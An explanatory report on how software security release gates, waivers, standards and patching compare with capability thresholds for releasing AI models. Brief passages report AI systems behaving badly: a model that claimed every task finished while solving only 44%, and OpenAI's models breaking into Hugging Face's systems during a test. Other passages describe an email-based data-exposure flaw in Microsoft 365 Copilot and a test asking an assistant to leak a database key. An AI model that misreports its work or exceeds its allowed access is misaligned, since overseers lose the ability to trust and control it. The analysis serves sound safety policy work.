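| Part of the waiver | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Reason | Replacing the component will take eight weeks, and the launch is in two. |
| Measures for now | The component runs without network access, and staff check every week for newly reported flaws. |
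| Plan | Two named engineers will replace it by 1 May. |
| Approval | The head of the division signs, because the team rated the risk as moderate. |
| Expiry | 15 May. If the old component is still in use, the team must apply again. |

A more severe risk needs a more senior person to sign the waiver. The company must also review the waiver before it expires if the risk changes, for example if someone reports a flaw in the component. The signature records who accepted the risk, and the expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect.

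### NIST's framework and its AI supplement

The US standards agency, NIST, covers many of the same points in its Secure Software Development Framework. Under version 1.1, from February 2022, organisations choose their own criteria for security checks and follow them throughout development. The framework sets no pass mark and lists no flaws that must block a release. NIST suggests that organisations record every approval, rejection and request for an exception, prevent staff from altering or deleting the evidence, and review approved exceptions periodically. Automated checks or a qualified person who did not work on the software's design should review that design.

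NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist, and two companies could both follow it while requiring very different levels of security for release. It therefore does more to make release decisions traceable than to make them strict. AI developers could adopt its record-keeping almost unchanged, since an auditor of a capability decision needs the same kind of record.

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, July 2024) extended the framework to AI models. Among other practices, it adds checking training and test data for tampering before use. It covers how to build models securely, but does not set a level of exploit ability at which a developer should hold a model back.

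### How strong an attacker must a product withstand?

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems, comes closer to a capability threshold. A laboratory searches the product for weaknesses, tries to exploit them, and scores each attack on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. A higher score means the attack requires a stronger attacker.

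The standard has five levels of vulnerability assessment. At the middle level, a product has to withstand any attack worth up to 13 points. An invented example shows how a capable AI model could affect the result:

| What the attack requires | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
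| Access to the product | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 | 5 |

An attack rated at 14 points is just beyond what the product has to withstand, so the laboratory notes the weakness and the product can still pass. If a strong model makes the same attack easy enough to rate at 5 points, the product fails, even though its code hasn't changed. A developer that releases such a model can therefore weaken security decisions that other companies made years earlier.

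The points could also be used to report exploit tests. A fall from 14 points to 5 would show how much easier an attack has become, which a pass rate of 40% doesn't. To measure that fall, testers would have to time people attempting the attack with and without the model, which costs far more than running an automated test.

### The EU's rule on known flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. It bars manufacturers from selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, so a theoretical weakness doesn't block a sale.

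This rule applies from 11 December 2027, along with most of the act. The reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

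The act also requires regular security tests, so a manufacturer cannot lawfully avoid the sales rule by not looking for flaws. AI models make such searches cheaper, so manufacturers will probably know about many more flaws by the time the rule applies. A high ExploitGym score would not breach the rule, because the score measures an AI model's skill at exploiting other companies' products, and the act defines a vulnerability as a weakness in the product itself.

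### What happens after release

Security teams expect some flaws to get past every check, so they limit how many people a flaw can affect and prepare to repair it. Microsoft releases new versions of its online services in widening "rings," first to the team that built them, then to all employees, then to users outside the company. A serious fault that shows up among employees does not reach most customers.

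*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft revision of NIST's framework, recommends staged releases with built-in waiting times for customers to report problems. If an update fails, the system should automatically return to its last working version. The draft also recommends protection against unauthorised rollbacks, because an attacker could otherwise restore an old version with a known flaw.

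In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the manufacturer and allows time for a patch before publishing the details. The manufacturer then releases the patch and explains who is affected. Microsoft's 2012 guide requires teams to plan for this before launch and to have someone on call at all hours. NIST advises companies to rehearse their response, look for the cause of each flaw, search the rest of the product for similar ones, and add a test that would catch the flaw if it came back.

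Teams that run online services also use error budgets, which set in advance how much failure is acceptable. A service that promises to be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has been down that long, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability, though it still releases urgent security patches. Error budgets suit failures that are tolerable in small numbers, such as slow pages or brief outages. A similar budget might work for a model's safeguards against minor misuse, but not for its safeguards against attacks on hospitals, because even one such attack would be unacceptable.

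### Model weights that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use all of these methods. Publishing the weights for download takes most of them away:

| Method | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | The developer admits more users as it gains confidence. | Possible only before publication, because anyone can then copy the files. |
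| Rollback | The developer can switch everyone to an older model. | Existing copies keep working. |
| Patch | New safeguards reach every user at once. | Users can ignore the new version or remove its safeguards. |
| Coordinated disclosure | The developer can fix a problem before others publish it. | Advance warning can help defenders prepare, but no fix reaches every copy. |
| Error budget | The developer can count failures and pause changes. | The developer can delay its next model, but sees few of the failures of this one. |

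Customers also ignore patches for ordinary software, sometimes for years, which usually puts them and the people who depend on them at risk. With a dangerous model, the user who refuses the update may be the attacker it was meant to stop, so even if 99% of users installed it, the other 1% could include everyone the developer was worried about.

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights could first offer the model on its own servers for several months. That would reveal some misuse and give software vendors time to fix flaws that the model can find. This period would be weak evidence about what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would still have to test a copy without them.

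### Defects and abilities

The invoicing team can fix the flaw its tests found, rerun the test, and keep the rest of the product. A model that writes a working exploit may not be faulty. Defenders want the same ability, and it draws on skills that programmers use, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why it crashes. A developer can't delete one exploit from the model the way an engineer deletes a faulty line. The developer can train the model to refuse, monitor its use or limit access, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the underlying ability remains.

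| | Security release gate | Capability trigger for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tests | The product's own code, settings and outside components | What the model can do, including to other people's systems |
| What a failure means | In a failed security test, the product has a defect to repair. | There is no failed test as such: a high score means that the model may need more tests, safeguards or limits on access. |
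| Who may waive the rule | A manager whose rank depends on the severity, for a limited time | Usually the developer's own leadership, which can also revise the rule |
| What evidence the team keeps | The flaw report, its severity, the repair, the retest and any waiver | Scores, test settings, transcripts and the reasons for the decision |
| What happens after release | Patches, public advisories and new tests | Monitoring, stronger safeguards or narrower access, if the developer still controls the model |

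Software security teams learn much more from a retest than AI developers do. If the original attack no longer works and the engineers understand why, they have good reason to believe they removed that defect. If a model refuses a prompt that used to get past its safeguards, the developer knows only that this prompt no longer works.

### Quality gates for AI applications

An application built around a model can have ordinary defects as well. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that could let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking anything. The remedy was a patch, as with other software. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) had already written a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar that covers flaws in AI systems, and Microsoft (2026) is now widening its development lifecycle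 to cover AI-specific security concerns.

Some teams also use pass rates to decide whether a new version of an AI application is good enough. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, studied a marketing assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whenever developers merged a change into the main version, a program put a bank of test questions to the assistant and compared five results with fixed lines:

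| Measure | Line | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a detected problem | At least 80% | 91.5% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept track of the context | At least 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers meet | Under 15 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | 96% |
| Answers with a source, where the question required one | At least 80% | 50% |

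A version moved forward if it met all five thresholds. If it narrowly missed one, engineers reviewed it, and if any result fell below 70% of its threshold, the gate rejected it. Over four weeks the gate approved 36 runs and rejected two. Both rejected runs had a task success rate of 100%, so a gate based only on task success would have approved them, but they gave sources for only half of the answers that needed them. As with the bug bar, excellent results on other measures could not make up for one serious weakness.

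Neither the 80% threshold for task success nor the 95% threshold for safety determined any release decision, so the study provides no evidence that either is set correctly. Maiorano set the task-success threshold below the 92% to 95% that the assistant had scored in earlier trials, so that developers could keep adding features while the gate blocked versions with widespread failures. That makes the threshold good for detecting sudden breakdowns, but it doesn't show that customers would accept one failure in five. The assistant had not yet launched to outside customers, so nobody could check how well the approved versions worked for them.

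Two people then judged 60 of the assistant's answers without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the answers, but one agreed with the gate on only 67% and the other on 63%, which is no better than chance given the mix of verdicts. Much of the disagreement arose because all 20 answers that the gate had failed were too slow or had taken the wrong path through the software, which can't be seen from the text. It is more worrying that an AI judge rejected nine of the 40 answers that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early.

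Maiorano's published outline of the gate's code contains an error. It applies the 70% rule to response time as it does to the other measures, although a lower time is better. As written, it would reject any version that responds in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate approved several such versions, so the working code must be different. A team that copied the outline would need to test the gate before relying on it.

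The 95% safety line is hard to defend by the standards of the bug bar. One of the safety tests asks the assistant to reveal the key to the company's customer database. In a bank of 100 tests, an assistant could reveal the key and still score 99%, which would pass even the 99% line Maiorano suggests for medical uses. A version that scored 70% would go to the engineers for review, because the automatic rejection line is 66.5%. The team could keep a percentage for minor failures and add a rule that exposing a key always blocks the release.

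A release criterion matters only if the company can't ignore the result. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work goes ahead, from a gate, which stops the next step. The gate also needs evidence other than the model's own report. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted its work as finished every time but had solved only 44% of the tasks.

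### What carries over to capability triggers

Severity rules carry over well. A developer could name in advance a few results so serious that one confirmed success triggers stronger safeguards, whatever the overall pass rate. A working attack on an up-to-date, fully protected browser is an obvious candidate, and including it would have required stronger safeguards for Astra despite its 38.1% on FrontierCyber. Critics could object that AI developers have no agreed severity ratings for abilities, and that a single success might be a fluke. Developers can check for grading errors and shortcuts before counting a success. A real success counts even if it took many attempts, since attackers can retry too.

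Regression tests, which check that an old fault has not returned, are useful for a model's safeguards. A developer can keep every prompt that once got past the safeguards and try the whole collection on each new model. But the developer may also train the model on those prompts, and would then need new attacks to find out whether the safeguards have improved more generally.

Expiring waivers may be the most valuable practice to borrow, because a finding that a model is below a threshold goes out of date. As tools improve and larger budgets become affordable, a model that failed in January may succeed in July. A named executive could sign the finding for six months, after which the developer would have to repeat the tests with the best tools then available. Booth, Ogata and colleagues similarly recommend that software companies periodically review earlier decisions, especially decisions not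 to issue an update. If a model's weights have already been published, a new finding would come too late to restrict it, but the developer could still warn defenders and reconsider its decision about the next model.

Incident reviews also transfer easily. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, a team following NIST's approach would find the cause, look for the same weakness in other test environments, and change the process that allowed it. Reviewers could also check whether earlier tests should have predicted what the models did, to help the developer correct its thresholds as well as its security.

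Claims about test coverage carry over poorly to AI models. Software testers can measure what share of a program's code their tests run and list the places where outside data enters it. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is secure, but testers can use coverage measurements to find code they haven't tested. No comparable list exists for a model's abilities, so nobody can say what percentage of possible attacks ExploitGym's 898 tasks cover.

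Patching is the part of software security practice that carries over worst to AI models, and the rest of the practice is tolerable only because of it. A security team that approves a release claims only that it knows of no flaw above a certain severity. A careless search could support the same claim, but the company can repair most of what the team missed. A finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability depends just as much on how hard the testers looked, but a developer that has published the weights can't make up for what they missed. Such a developer therefore needs much stronger evidence before release than a software company needs for an ordinary product.
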